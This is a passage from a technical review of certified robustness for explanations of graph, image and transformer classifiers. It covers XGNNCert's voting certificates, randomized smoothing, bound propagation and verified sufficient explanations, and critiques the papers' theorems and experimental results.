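The explanation's limit of 6 would not hold here, because the edge votes depend on the winning class. Four changed edges could turn 38 to 32 into 34 to 36. The system would then discard the edge votes from the 34 subgraphs that still support the old class and count those from the 36 that support the new one, 32 of which it had previously ignored. Four changed edges can therefore alter far more than four of an edge's votes, and the inequality for M_edge no longer applies. The image certificates discussed earlier remain true when the class flips, but this certificate's bound on the explanation depends on its bound on the prediction.

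The paper's pseudocode omits the filter and collects edge votes from every subgraph. But it still computes each subgraph's explanation for the winning class, so a flip could change all the edge votes here too.

The guarantee also requires the explanation method to return the same scores whenever it runs on the same subgraph. GNNExplainer, a well-known method, does not. When Li and colleagues ran it five times with no attacker involved, 37 to 77 per cent of the listed edges differed between runs, depending on the dataset. They instead used PGExplainer, ReFine and GSAT, which are more stable.

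### What the voting costs in accuracy

The table compares the original systems with XGNNCert in its default setting, which uses 70 groups, GCN (a common GNN) and PGExplainer. Explanation accuracy is the share of listed edges that belong to the true explanation. The true explanation is the shape or ring in the dataset's name, except in FC, where it is a combination of fluoride and a carbonyl group.

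| Dataset | Class accuracy, original | Class accuracy, XGNNCert | Explanation accuracy, original | Explanation accuracy, XGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG+House | 92.0% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| SG+Diamond | 96.5% | 93.5% | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| SG+Wheel | 91.5% | 90.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Benzene | 75.8% | 72.3% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| FC | 71.1% | 69.2% | 53.1% | 37.3% |

According to the abstract, the guarantee doesn't compromise the original GNN's predictive performance. That is roughly fair for the artificial graphs but less so for the real molecules. On FC, the explanations lose almost a third of their accuracy. With 50 groups, their accuracy rises to 45.2 per cent, still well below the original. The class accuracy of GIN, another GNN, falls from 80.0 to 71.4 per cent on FC.

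Even these figures depend on training the classifier on hybrid subgraphs as well as ordinary graphs. A classifier trained only on ordinary graphs mislabelled 35 to 65 per cent of the hybrid subgraphs at T = 30, because they look so unlike its training graphs. Li and colleagues trained the explanation methods on ordinary graphs only, partly because some subgraphs contain none of the edges that matter.

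More groups generally give a larger certified size, since more votes allow larger leads. But each group then contains less of the graph, which tends to reduce accuracy.

### How far the main result goes

On SG+House, Li and colleagues report that at least 2 of the 5 true explanatory edges stay in the explanation when an attacker changes 6.2 edges on average. The theorem doesn't support this claim as stated. The claim would be a strong guarantee, since 6.2 edges are 40 per cent of the edges in an average graph in that dataset.

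Giving k = 5 for SG+House is a harmless error. The paper's dataset statistics give k = 6, which matches the six edges of a square with a two-edged roof.

The attacker's permitted moves matter more. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker never deletes an edge on the original list, because someone would easily notice. The proof needs this assumption, but the formal definition refers to any attack. An attacker who could delete listed edges could remove five of the six, leaving at most one in common, so a guarantee of two can't hold for more than four changes. The reported average of 6.2 is possible only because the theorem excludes these deletions, which are the most direct way to change the explanation. The bound on the prediction doesn't need the assumption and covers every choice of M edges.

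The assumption is plausible for a chemist who knows the drug and would notice if a bond were missing from its ring. It is less plausible for a user who has only the altered graph. That user would have to calculate the certificate for the altered graph and reason backwards, as the doctor did with her X-ray. If the attacker added an edge that is now on the list, going back to the original means deleting a listed edge, which the certificate doesn't cover. The user can still conclude that the class was the same before the attack, but not that the two explanations share λ edges.

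The word "true" is also too strong. The theorem compares the explanation after the attack with the one before it, and Li and colleagues assume that the earlier one was accurate. At 72.5 per cent accuracy, a list of six edges contains between one and two wrong ones on average, so the two edges that the theorem protects might be wrong.

The figure of 6.2 is an average over the test graphs, so some graphs tolerate fewer changes. The system may withstand more changes than the theorem guarantees, because Li and colleagues leave open whether their bound is the best possible. The bound assumes that an attacker can make every affected subgraph vote in the worst way for both the class and the edges, which a real attack may not achieve.

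Li and colleagues also tested the system against a prediction-preserving attack that changed two edges outside the list. Depending on the dataset, 48 to 84 per cent of the listed edges changed with V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a proof, compared with 0 to 7.4 per cent with XGNNCert. A large difference is expected because two changed edges can affect at most 2 of the 70 subgraphs. A stable list can still be inaccurate, however. On FC, only 1.4 per cent of the edges XGNNCert listed changed, but about 60 per cent of the edges it listed in the same comparison were wrong.

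### How much the votes depend on the graph

Dividing the edges into groups limits the attacker, but it also limits how much information the classifier gets about the graph. An average SG+House graph has about 16 edges, which can occupy at most 16 of the 70 groups. The other 54 or more hybrid subgraphs contain only filler, which is the same for any graph with the same nodes and node features. Their votes can't depend on whether the graph contains a house, except through information in the nodes and their features.

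This raises the possibility that some of the certified robustness comes from the classifier making little use of the edges. It doesn't prove that the classifier ignores them, because 16 votes can decide a close result.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, suggest testing a certificate against edge changes by comparing it with a network that reads only the node features. That network's accuracy stays the same however many edges change. The certificate adds something only if its certified accuracy, the share of cases that are both correct and provably stable, exceeds this baseline. They find that an earlier voting certificate for classifying individual nodes falls below the baseline, and call it vacuous. Li and colleagues report no such baseline for XGNNCert, so it's unclear whether their class guarantee would exceed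 it.

A classifier that always answered "no" would have a perfect prediction certificate, because no change to a graph could alter its answer. On FC, only 3,254 of the roughly 8,700 molecules have a true explanation. If these are the molecules that contain the structure, that classifier would score about 62 per cent. XGNNCert with 90 groups scores 63.1 per cent using GCN and 62.0 per cent using a third GNN, GraphSAGE.

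### Node order and cost

The hash uses node numbers, so listing a molecule's atoms in a different order can put every bond in a different group. The class and the explanation may then change even though the attacker has changed no edges. Converting every graph to a standard order first could avoid this, but changing a few edges might alter that order, and the guarantee would then fail.

Li and colleagues shuffled the nodes of the two molecule datasets five times. Explanation accuracy averaged 46.6 per cent on Benzene, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and 35.8 per cent on FC, with a standard deviation of 3.7. These are averages over many molecules, so they don't show whether individual explanations stayed the same.

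They didn't report this test for the artificial graphs, where the order may matter more. Without filler, explanation accuracy on SG+House was 5.3 per cent, although picking six of the 16 edges at random would score nearly 40 per cent. Each edge gets at most one vote, so most edges are tied, and the system breaks ties by picking the lowest-numbered edges. The score is most likely poor because the dataset numbers the house's nodes last.

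Gosch and colleagues avoid the problem by hashing the features of an edge's two nodes instead of the nodes' numbers, so that the hash is the same in both directions. This would work poorly for molecules if the only feature were the chemical element, because every bond between two carbon atoms would go into the same group. It also requires that the attacker not change the features.

The method computes T explanations per graph, 70 by default, so it takes about T times as long as the base explanation method, though the explanations can be computed in parallel. Memory is not a problem for a molecule with 20 atoms, but it is a greater obstacle than running time for large graphs, because the filler grows with the square of the number of nodes. A graph with 10,000 nodes has about 50 million possible edges, so 70 hybrid subgraphs would contain about a billion filler edges.

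In return, checking the guarantee requires only counting votes. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a different guarantee, in which part of the graph must still explain the network's result after an attacker flips up to a set number of node pairs. Some versions of this problem are tractable, but others are co-NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. XGNNCert avoids this difficulty by certifying a voting system that makes the proof easy. As with randomized smoothing, the proof covers only the new voting system.

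### Later work on voting certificates

XGNNCert builds on *GNNCert* (Xia et al., 2024), which used hashing and voting to certify graph classifiers' predictions against changes to edges and node features. Most later work has extended the guarantee for predictions without covering explanations.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) allows the attacker to add and delete nodes and change their features, as well as change edges. One of its two methods replaces each edge with two directed edges and groups these by the node they leave. A new node then affects only one group, however many edges the attacker attaches to it. When the attacker makes 10 changes, about 60 per cent of graphs are still provably classified correctly. The system also runs on a shopping network with 2 million nodes, far more than XGNNCert's filler would allow.

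XGNNCert keeps the set of nodes fixed, and it would be difficult to combine with Li and Wang's method. Their method relies on sparse subgraphs, where a node's features affect the result only through the few edges attached to it. XGNNCert's filler connects nearly every node in nearly every subgraph, so a change to one atom's features could alter almost all the votes. Neither the class nor the edge list would then have a useful guarantee.

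Other researchers study altered training data instead of altered inputs. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) protects predictions against an attacker who changes edges, nodes or features in the training graphs. Gosch and colleagues consider an attacker who changes edges or labels during training. They encounter the same sparsity that led to XGNNCert's filler. In a citation network, dividing the edges into more than 50 groups left almost no connections within a group.

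They address this by training a GNN on each group and adding edges between nodes that it confidently places in the same class. Each group's additions depend only on that group's edges, so one changed edge still affects only one vote. The added edges reflect what the network has learned about the nodes, whereas XGNNCert's filler is the same for every graph. They might also give an explanation method more informative subgraphs, but Gosch and colleagues certify only the predictions. Certifying explanations would require a further step, because an explanation method could highlight an added edge that isn't in the original graph.

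## Certifying both by smoothing or by bound propagation

XGNNCert protects a graph because changing a few edges affects only a few votes. An attacker who can slightly alter every pixel of an X-ray affects every part of the image, so voting over parts no longer limits the damage. A joint certificate against such changes has to come from randomized smoothing, which works on large photographs, or from bound propagation, which so far works only on small networks.

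### Assembling a certificate from noisy copies

Suppose that one proof keeps the prediction fixed up to a distance R_pred, and another keeps the map within its tolerance up to R_exp. If both distances use the same norm, no change smaller than

R_joint = min(R_pred, R_exp)

can violate either guarantee. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Anani and colleagues combine the two kinds of proof, but the combination follows directly from their theorems.

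With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, a certified pixel can't switch between important and unimportant within a distance of 0.101. The prediction formula takes the same form if one cautiously assigns all the remaining votes to a single rival class:

R_pred = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The class can therefore be treated as one more pixel. Suppose "pneumonia" wins on noisy copies of the X-ray with probability 0.80. Since Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.842, the prediction radius is 0.126, which is larger than the map's radius of 0.101, so the prediction is certified everywhere the map is. If the probability is only 0.60, the prediction radius falls to 0.038. For perturbations between 0.038 and 0.101, only the explanation has a guarantee, and an attacker may be able to flip the diagnosis.

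| Probability of the top class | Prediction radius | Explanation radius | Joint radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.038 | 0.101 | 0.038 |
| 0.75 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.80 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.95 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

If the two proofs use different norms, one of them has to be converted. An ℓ∞ certificate for changes of up to 0.025 per pixel also covers every change with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.025, because no pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 size of the whole change. The opposite conversion divides the radius by √d, because a change of ε in each of d values has an ℓ2 size of √d·ε. An ℓ2 radius of 0.101 on an ImageNet photograph therefore shrinks to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00026.

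Both certificates rest on samples, so each can be wrong. If each fails with a probability of at most 0.001, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most 0.002. This limit holds even when the two failures are related, so both tests can use the same noisy copies. The class should be chosen using a separate small batch, because a class chosen for doing well in one batch tends to look better in that batch than it really is.

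The probabilities in the table are also lower limits, not observed shares. If "pneumonia" wins on 80 of 100 copies, the lower limit on its true probability, at 99.9 per cent confidence, is about 0.65, which gives a radius of 0.059. If the true probability is 0.80, it takes about 700 copies to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing, at the same confidence, that it exceeds 0.75.

Once the explanation certificate has been computed, the prediction certificate takes almost no extra computation, apart from running any extra noisy copies it needs. The software has to run the network on each noisy copy to compute its gradient map, and that run also returns a class.

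### One model to deploy, certify and explain

Since smoothing certifies only the smoothed model, the doctor has to see the class that wins the vote, not the base model's answer. The prediction and the explanation map also have to use the same noise level, because smoothing with σ = 0.5 and with σ = 0.15 produces two different models, and a map from one doesn't explain the other.

The software also has to select which class the maps explain. It can pick the winning class c first and then compute the map for c on every copy, which avoids averaging maps for different classes. Inside the joint radius, c still wins after an attack, so the software explains the same class as before and the doctor sees the certified map. Beyond the prediction radius, the winning class can change, and the doctor would then see a map for another class, which the certificate does not cover. Any certificate that holds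 the class fixed has the same limitation.

Even with the right class, it isn't obvious that an average of many maps explains the smoothed model. For plain gradients it does. Let p_c(x) be the base model's probability for class c, and let P_c(x) be its average over Gaussian noise z:

P_c(x) = E[p_c(x + z)].

Moving x slightly moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the change in the average is the average of the changes:

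∇P_c(x) = E[∇p_c(x + z)].

The averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of the smoothed probabilities. This is a standard result, and it holds for ordinary ReLU networks because their probabilities have no jumps. The averaged gradient therefore explains the smoothed model, not the base model, and the two can differ a great deal. For example, the earlier score s(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a slope of 10 at x = 0, but averaging the slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives almost zero, which is correct for the smoothed score but badly wrong for the original.

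The identity doesn't carry over directly to a model that counts votes, as the one by Cohen and colleagues does. Each vote is 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and so is the average gradient. But the share of votes does change with x. One remedy is to deploy a smoothed model that averages probabilities instead of votes. The bell-curve argument still certifies it. Another is to keep the votes and use

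∇P_c(x) = E[z · 1(f(x + z) = c)]/σ²,

where P_c is now the share of votes and 1(·) equals 1 if the copy votes for c and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the noise patterns that led to a vote for c. It is exact, but each pixel's true value is tiny compared with the noise, so it takes far more copies than averaging gradients does.

The identity fails for binarized maps. Suppose that on nine noisy copies in ten, the class probability has a slope of 1 for pixel A and 0.5 for pixel B. On the remaining copies, the slopes are 0 for A and 20 for B. The average slopes are 0.9 for A and 2.45 for B, so the smoothed model is much more sensitive to B. If only one of the two pixels can be labelled "important", A gets the label on 90 per cent of the copies, and the pixel method would certify A as important and B as unimportant. These labels match the ranking on most noisy copies but not the gradient of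 the smoothed model, which makes the prediction. The identity also fails if absolute values are taken before averaging, because slopes of 1 and −1 no longer cancel.

One could certify the averaged gradient directly, without binarizing, but the guarantee is weak. For any average of numbers between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise, an attack of ℓ2 size ρ can change the average's gradient by at most 0.484·ρ/σ². This limit comes from differentiating the Gaussian average twice, and none of the explanation certificates described earlier uses it. With σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.101, the gradient may change by up to 2.17. But when the smoothed probability is 0.80, the gradient can't be longer than 1.87, so the guarantee doesn't exclude a complete reversal of the map. At this noise level, a designer has to choose between a useful certificate for a map that only approximates the smoothed model's gradient and a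 certificate for the exact gradient that guarantees almost nothing.

### Transformers with both guarantees

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, built both guarantees into a single definition. Inside a vision transformer, attention weights determine how strongly the patches of a picture influence one another, and users often read these weights as an explanation. Hu and colleagues call the attention faithful at x if every x' within a distance R satisfies

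V_k(w(x'), w(x)) ≥ β and D_α(ȳ(x)‖ȳ(x')) ≤ γ.

Here w is the attention vector, V_k is the top-k overlap, ȳ is the probability distribution over classes, and D_α is the Rényi divergence, which Liu and colleagues had already used for certified maps. If γ is small enough, the top class can't change.

To show why stable ranks aren't enough, Hu and colleagues compare the attention vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2). Both rank the patches in the same order, but later layers also use the sizes of the values, so the predictions can differ. Despite the name, both conditions concern stability, and neither tests whether the attention reflects what the model computes.

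To satisfy them, Hu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the picture, remove most of it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones), and pass the result to the transformer. They repeat this many times. The denoiser lets an off-the-shelf transformer cope with the noise, and it doesn't weaken the proof. For two pictures at a distance of up to R, the divergence between their noisy versions is at most

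αR²/(2σ²),

and no later processing can increase it. If T_pred is the divergence needed to change the top class and T_exp the divergence needed to push the overlap below β, then both guarantees hold as long as αR²/(2σ²) is below T_pred and T_exp. Strictly, the part about attention applies to the average attention vector, and its entries have to be positive and add up to 1.

Their algorithm calculates one radius for the prediction and one for the attention and returns the smaller, which is the rule for R_joint. The divergence argument gives a somewhat smaller prediction radius than the bell curve. With σ = 0.15 and class probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the radius is 0.101 instead of 0.126.

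The algorithm doesn't yet give a certificate, because it treats observed shares as true probabilities. If two noisy copies are tested and both get the same class, the observed share is 1 and the formula returns an infinite prediction radius. At 99.9 per cent confidence, two matching copies show only that the true probability is above 0.03, and even ten out of ten show only that it is above 0.501. The printed formula also leaves the denoiser out of the prediction step, although the attention vector comes from the denoised picture. A literal implementation would therefore compute the two radii for different models.

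The experiments test attacks far larger than any the proof could cover. By default, the noise level σ is 8/255, and the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255. On a picture with 150,528 colour values, such an attack can have an ℓ2 size of 12.2. At this noise level, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of less than 0.1 even for a class probability of 0.999. The reported resistance to these attacks is therefore empirical. Hu and colleagues test the calculated radius, R, separately by attacking pictures that the model had classified correctly within R. The attacks changed the class of 23 per cent of these pictures at a distance of 1.5R and 64 per cent at 2R, which suggests that the radius isn't far too cautious. They didn't report a similar test for the attention.

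Denoising one copy takes about 0.32 seconds, which Hu and colleagues describe as fast. They suggest repeating it up to 100,000 times per picture, which would take almost nine hours at that rate.

### Errors in the theorems and a partial reproduction

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, checked both the mathematics and the experiments.

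Kurek and colleagues first object that the theorem that a small enough γ keeps the top class unchanged allows γ to equal the threshold. Two classes can tie at that value, so the theorem needs a strict inequality. They call this a counterexample, but their argument confuses the underlying lemma with its converse. The lemma shows that the class can change only if the divergence is at least the threshold, and they infer that this much divergence always changes the class. Their correction is still right, but it makes no practical difference to the radius.

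The order of the two distributions causes a more serious error, which they don't mention. Rényi divergence isn't symmetric, and the threshold is valid for D_α(ȳ(x')‖ȳ(x)), while the original definition limits D_α(ȳ(x)‖ȳ(x')). Suppose the class probabilities change from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.49, 0.51). With α = 2, the top class changes even though the divergence in the original order is 0.33, below the threshold of 0.45. Kurek and colleagues reverse the order when they restate the definition, which repairs the theorem. The smoothing certificate holds in either order, because the divergence between two equally noisy images is the same in both directions.

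Kurek and colleagues also object to the theorem on how much noise is enough. Its proof relies on a lemma about the smallest divergence that keeps the top-k overlap at β or more, which is zero because an unchanged map has perfect overlap. The proof needs the smallest divergence that pushes the overlap below β. Kurek and colleagues judge the proof insufficient and substitute a threshold from Liu and colleagues. The original formula appears to give a valid threshold for pushing the overlap below β, though, so the mistake may be in how Hu and colleagues stated the lemma.

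The replacement theorem has an error of its own. As printed, it guarantees both properties if σ² is no larger than the larger of two thresholds:

σ² ≤ max(αR²/(2T_exp), αR²/(2T_pred)).

The printed inequality is reversed. More noise makes two pictures harder to tell apart, so the guarantee requires σ² to exceed the larger of the two thresholds. The steps of the proof lead to σ² > αR²/(2T_pred) and σ² > αR²/(2T_exp), and the original theorem has the correct sign. With R = 0.1, α = 1.5 and class probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the prediction requires σ > 0.148. If the overlap requires σ > 0.12, certifying both requires σ > 0.148. The printed condition would accept any σ up to 0.148, including no noise.

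The experiments broadly support the claim that noise and denoising make the maps more stable under attack. Kurek and colleagues used the maps to outline the main object in ImageNet pictures and compared the outlines with human ones. For the explanation method that Hu and colleagues used, the share of correctly assigned pixels rose from 73 to 77 per cent on a standard vision transformer, compared with a rise from 73 to 76 per cent in the original. But on a second transformer, DeiT, the share fell from 66 to 60 per cent for maps made from raw attention.

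Other results didn't match. Kurek and colleagues noticed that the original results table follows a regular pattern in all but two of its cells. Each explanation method scores exactly 0.02 above the next on nearly every measure, DeiT scores exactly 0.01 above the standard transformer, and a third network scores exactly 0.02 above it. Separate measurements on three networks and three datasets wouldn't normally differ by such regular amounts. Hu and colleagues told Kurek's group that the public code was out of date but never supplied the current version, so the original figures deserve little weight for now.

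Adding noise and denoising made the tests much slower. Outlining objects with the standard transformer took 57 minutes without these steps and just over 10 hours with them. One classification test went from 35 minutes to more than 9 hours, about 16 times as long. Kurek and colleagues followed the original demonstration code and used only two noisy copies per picture in these tests, but a certificate would need hundreds or thousands.

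### Intervals for the scores and the gradients

Bound propagation avoids sampling and certifies the network the hospital actually runs. The forward pass bounds the class scores and the backward pass bounds the gradient map, so one calculation can supply both guarantees.

A small network with two inputs shows how this works. Let the margin between its two classes be

m = ReLU(2a − b) − 0.5·ReLU(a − 2b),

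with a = 1 and b = 0.4, and let an attacker change each input by up to 0.1. Going forwards, 2a − b lies between 1.3 and 1.9, and a − 2b lies between −0.1 and 0.5. The first ReLU therefore returns between 1.3 and 1.9, and the second between 0 and 0.5. The margin is at least 1.3 − 0.25 = 1.05, so the class can't flip.

In the backward pass, the first ReLU is active throughout the ball, so its slope is 1. The second may be active or not, so its slope t is between 0 and 1. The derivative of m with respect to a is 2 − 0.5t, which is between 1.5 and 2, and the derivative with respect to b is −1 + t, which is between −1 and 0. So input a is more important than input b everywhere in the ball. This completes the joint certificate, which has no chance of sampling error and uses the ℓ∞ norm for both halves.

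Wicker and colleagues do the same kind of calculation for whole networks. In a real network, many ReLUs can be active or inactive inside the ball, and each one widens the gradient intervals in every earlier layer. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. This penalty reaches zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the ball, so the training pushes the network towards being linear around each training example.

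On handwritten digits, the explanation certificate for the resulting fully connected networks covered a perturbation ball containing every possible picture. No choice of pixel values between 0 and 1 could put the explanation into a corner of the image. No useful classifier can have a prediction certificate for the same ball, because the ball includes examples of all ten digits. The prediction therefore limits the joint radius, however strong the explanation certificate is.

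Wicker and colleagues also certified the predictions of these networks at smaller radii, using an existing interval method, and found that training for stable explanations produced considerable certified robustness of predictions. Training for certified predictions, in turn, seems to make explanations easier to certify, because it narrows the gradient intervals. Their average width on 100 chest X-rays was 10.199 after ordinary training and 0.026 after training for certified predictions. Training for stable explanations reduced it by roughly another factor of a hundred.

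They report the two kinds of result separately and don't give the share of pictures with both, but the separate shares imply a minimum. If 80 per cent of pictures had certified explanations and 70 per cent had certified predictions at the same radius, at least 50 per cent would have both.

The networks are small, and the largest have just over half a million parameters. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers, with 128 neurons per layer according to the main text and 256 according to the appendix. The convolutional ones have two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. Obtaining the guarantee also reduces accuracy. On digits, accuracy fell by about 2 per cent for each increase of 0.01 in the perturbation size used in training. On colour pictures of blood cells, it fell by 20 per cent, while the share of certified explanations rose from 0 to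 73 per cent.

This method doesn't scale to larger networks. Wicker and colleagues couldn't obtain useful bounds for VGG16, an image network from 2014, and their backward pass doesn't handle pooling or batch normalization, which many image networks use. Exact methods would give narrower intervals, but the computation they need grows exponentially.

### How far prediction certificates reach in 2026

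A joint certificate can't extend further than its prediction half, so progress on certifying predictions sets the limit for both. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured the current drawbacks of certifying predictions on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. That radius allows a change of 36 brightness steps in one colour value, or about a tenth of a step in every value.

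With σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing certified the predictions for 70 per cent of the photographs. The predictions were certified and correct for 56 per cent, so about one certified prediction in five was wrong. Each photograph took 2,000 runs of the network, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. For comparison, Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a 2023 method that verifies the network directly. It needs one run, but its predictions, made with a different kind of network, were certified and correct for only 35 per cent of photographs.

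They propose an alternative that takes fewer runs, using a quick test based on one noisy run to determine whether to trust a prediction. The designer tunes the test in advance on unlabelled pictures. Choosing the class by majority vote still takes 50 runs, which brings the total to 51. The test accepted 56 per cent of the photographs. Using the full certificate for the rejected photographs raises the share to 72 per cent and the average number of runs to 829.

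The test that needs less computation gives a weaker guarantee. Averaged over many future pictures, it will accept a prediction that an attacker has flipped in at most 5 per cent of cases. Ordinary smoothing also has a small chance of error, but its guarantee applies to the particular picture. A hospital can learn from the less demanding test how often its system may fail, but a doctor learns much less from it about the X-ray in front of her.

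These figures don't translate directly into joint certificates, because predictions and explanations are easier to certify at different noise levels. For a radius of 0.14, the classifier must assign 61 per cent of the noisy copies to the same class at σ = 0.5, but 82 per cent at σ = 0.15, which Anani and colleagues used for most of their maps. More noise would make the prediction radius easier to reach, but they found that it lowers the share of certified pixels for most explanation methods. They also didn't report how often the predicted class stayed the same under noise, so their results don't give the share of joint certificates.

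Most of the computation is likely to go into the maps. With 2,000 noisy copies, a gradient method needs a forward and a backward pass for each copy, which is perhaps two or three times the computation needed to certify the prediction alone. RISE uses 6,000 masks per map, so it would need 12 million runs of the network for a single photograph.

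## Explanations that are themselves guarantees about the prediction

A joint certificate for an attribution map takes two proofs, but some explanations need only one because they are themselves claims about which class the classifier returns. Proving such an explanation also proves something about the prediction, though often for far fewer altered inputs than a prediction certificate covers.

### Features that settle the class

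A sufficient explanation is a set S of features that settles the class, whatever happens to the other features inside the perturbation ball:

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and x'_i = x_i for every i in S: f(x') = f(x).

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) surveys this approach and calls S an abductive explanation if it is also minimal, meaning that no smaller part of S would be sufficient.

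The formula is a prediction certificate with one extra condition, that x' agrees with x on S. If S is empty, this condition disappears, so the empty set is sufficient exactly when the prediction is certified over the whole ball. The set of all features is always sufficient because only x agrees with x on every feature, but its sufficiency guarantees nothing about other inputs.

Suppose a classifier receives three yes-or-no findings: a cloudy patch, a fever and a cough. It predicts "pneumonia" if there is a patch and at least one of the other two. The patient has all three, so x = (1, 1, 1). The attacker may change any of them, so the ball contains all eight inputs.

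| Findings held fixed (S) | Inputs that agree with x on S | Always "pneumonia"? |
|---|---|---|
| None | All eight | No, (0, 1, 1) fails |
| Patch | 111, 110, 101, 100 | No, 100 fails |
| Fever | 111, 110, 011, 010 | No, 011 and 010 fail |
| Cough | 111, 101, 011, 001 | No, 011 and 001 fail |
| Patch, fever | 111, 110 | Yes |
| Patch, cough | 111, 101 | Yes |
| Fever, cough | 111, 011 | No, 011 fails |
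| All three | 111 | Yes |

The two minimal explanations are {patch, fever} and {patch, cough}. The first guarantees that the cough makes no difference as long as the patch and the fever stay. An attacker who erases the patch still gets "no pneumonia", and the certificate remains valid because the altered input no longer agrees with x on S. In general, a larger S gives the attacker more features to exploit.

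Which sets of findings are sufficient also depends on the ball. If the attacker may change only one finding, {patch} is sufficient. If that one finding must be the fever or the cough, the empty set is sufficient and the prediction is certified.

A minimal explanation that isn't empty proves that the prediction is not robust. Removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee, so the ball must contain an input with a different class. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages its results over non-robust pictures only. A doctor whose diagnosis withstands every change in the ball would get an empty explanation and learn nothing about which pixels matter. To get a non-empty one, she would have to enlarge the ball until the diagnosis fails.

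A set of features S that is sufficient at x isn't always sufficient at an altered input x'. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets the other features take any value in their whole range, not just values close to the original. Under that definition, S remains a minimal explanation for every x' that agrees with x on S, because the same inputs agree with x and x' on those features. The classifier therefore gives x' the same class, although a solver might return a different minimal set there. If the other features are instead limited to a ball around the input, the ball moves with the input, and S may no longer be sufficient at x'.

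### How solvers find these sets

The basic procedure starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a verifier checks whether any input in the ball changes the class when only the freed features and the new candidate may vary. If none does, the candidate stays free. Otherwise it joins the explanation.

In the example, a solver that starts with the fever can free it but then can't free the cough or the patch, so it returns {patch, cough}. If it starts with the cough, it returns {patch, fever}. Testing the fever and the cough separately and freeing both would be a mistake, because each can be freed only while the other stays fixed.

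Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this mistake by limiting the combined effect of all the freed pixels. They use bound propagation to calculate how much each pixel could reduce the margin over each rival class, then free pixels as long as the combined reduction stays below the margin. After several rounds, an exact solver removes any pixels that the bounds kept unnecessarily.

On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the resulting sets averaged 224 of 784 pixels for a fully connected network and 114 for a convolutional one, compared with 280 and 160 for the earlier method VERIX+. On one of the two traffic-sign networks, the average rose from 313 to 333 features, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe their sets as consistently smaller. Sets this large are hard for a person to understand as a reason for the prediction.

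Exact checks scale poorly. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods could establish minimality only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time, and the usual procedure then includes the pixel being checked in the explanation as a precaution.

De Palma and colleagues tested this procedure on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing changes of up to 0.25 per pixel and 60 seconds per check. On average over three digits, it took about four hours per picture and returned 452 pixels. It found no altered picture that changed the class, so a user couldn't tell whether the prediction was fragile or the verifier was slow.

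Their alternative sorts the pixels into three groups. Invariants are pixels that the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the predicted class. Unknowns are pixels on which the verifier ran out of time, and counterfactuals are pixels for which it found an input with a different class. The search lets the unknown pixels vary too, which makes inputs with a different class easier to find.

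On the same digits, this took 74 minutes per picture and found an average of 207 counterfactual pixels, 249 unknown pixels and about 327 invariant pixels. The guarantee covers an attacker who changes only the invariant pixels. The counterfactuals prove that an attacker who may change every pixel can flip the class.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the work by merging neurons that behave alike. The sufficient set that the verifier finds on the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The method then splits the merged neurons step by step, shrinking the set until it is minimal.

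In this field, "certified" can also mean that the solver's answer has been independently checked, which matters because a solver is a complicated program that may contain errors. Anyone can check a claim that some input changes the class by running the classifier on that input. A claim that no such input exists requires a proof that a second, simpler program can verify. According to Marques-Silva, researchers had achieved this for explanations only with monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature rises. Such a check guards against solver errors, but it doesn't enlarge the set of altered inputs that the explanation covers.

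### Revealing and hiding parts of a picture

A sufficient explanation allows the other features to take new values. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) instead keep every feature at its true value and vary which features are visible. In one of their examples, a classifier is given only the most important quarter of a chest X-ray, and revealing one more patch raises its probability for "pneumonia" from 30 to 50 per cent.

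An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if revealing up to r more features never changes the class that the classifier predicts from the explanation alone. One way to guarantee this is to smooth the classifier with random masks, each of which keeps each feature with probability λ and sets it to zero otherwise. The smoothed model averages the class probabilities over the masks.

Revealing one feature can affect the result only on masks that keep it, which happens with probability λ. Each averaged probability therefore changes by at most λ per revealed feature. This is the Lipschitz condition on masking. If p_A and p_B are the two highest averaged probabilities when only the explanation is visible, the class holds up to

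r = (p_A − p_B)/(2λ).

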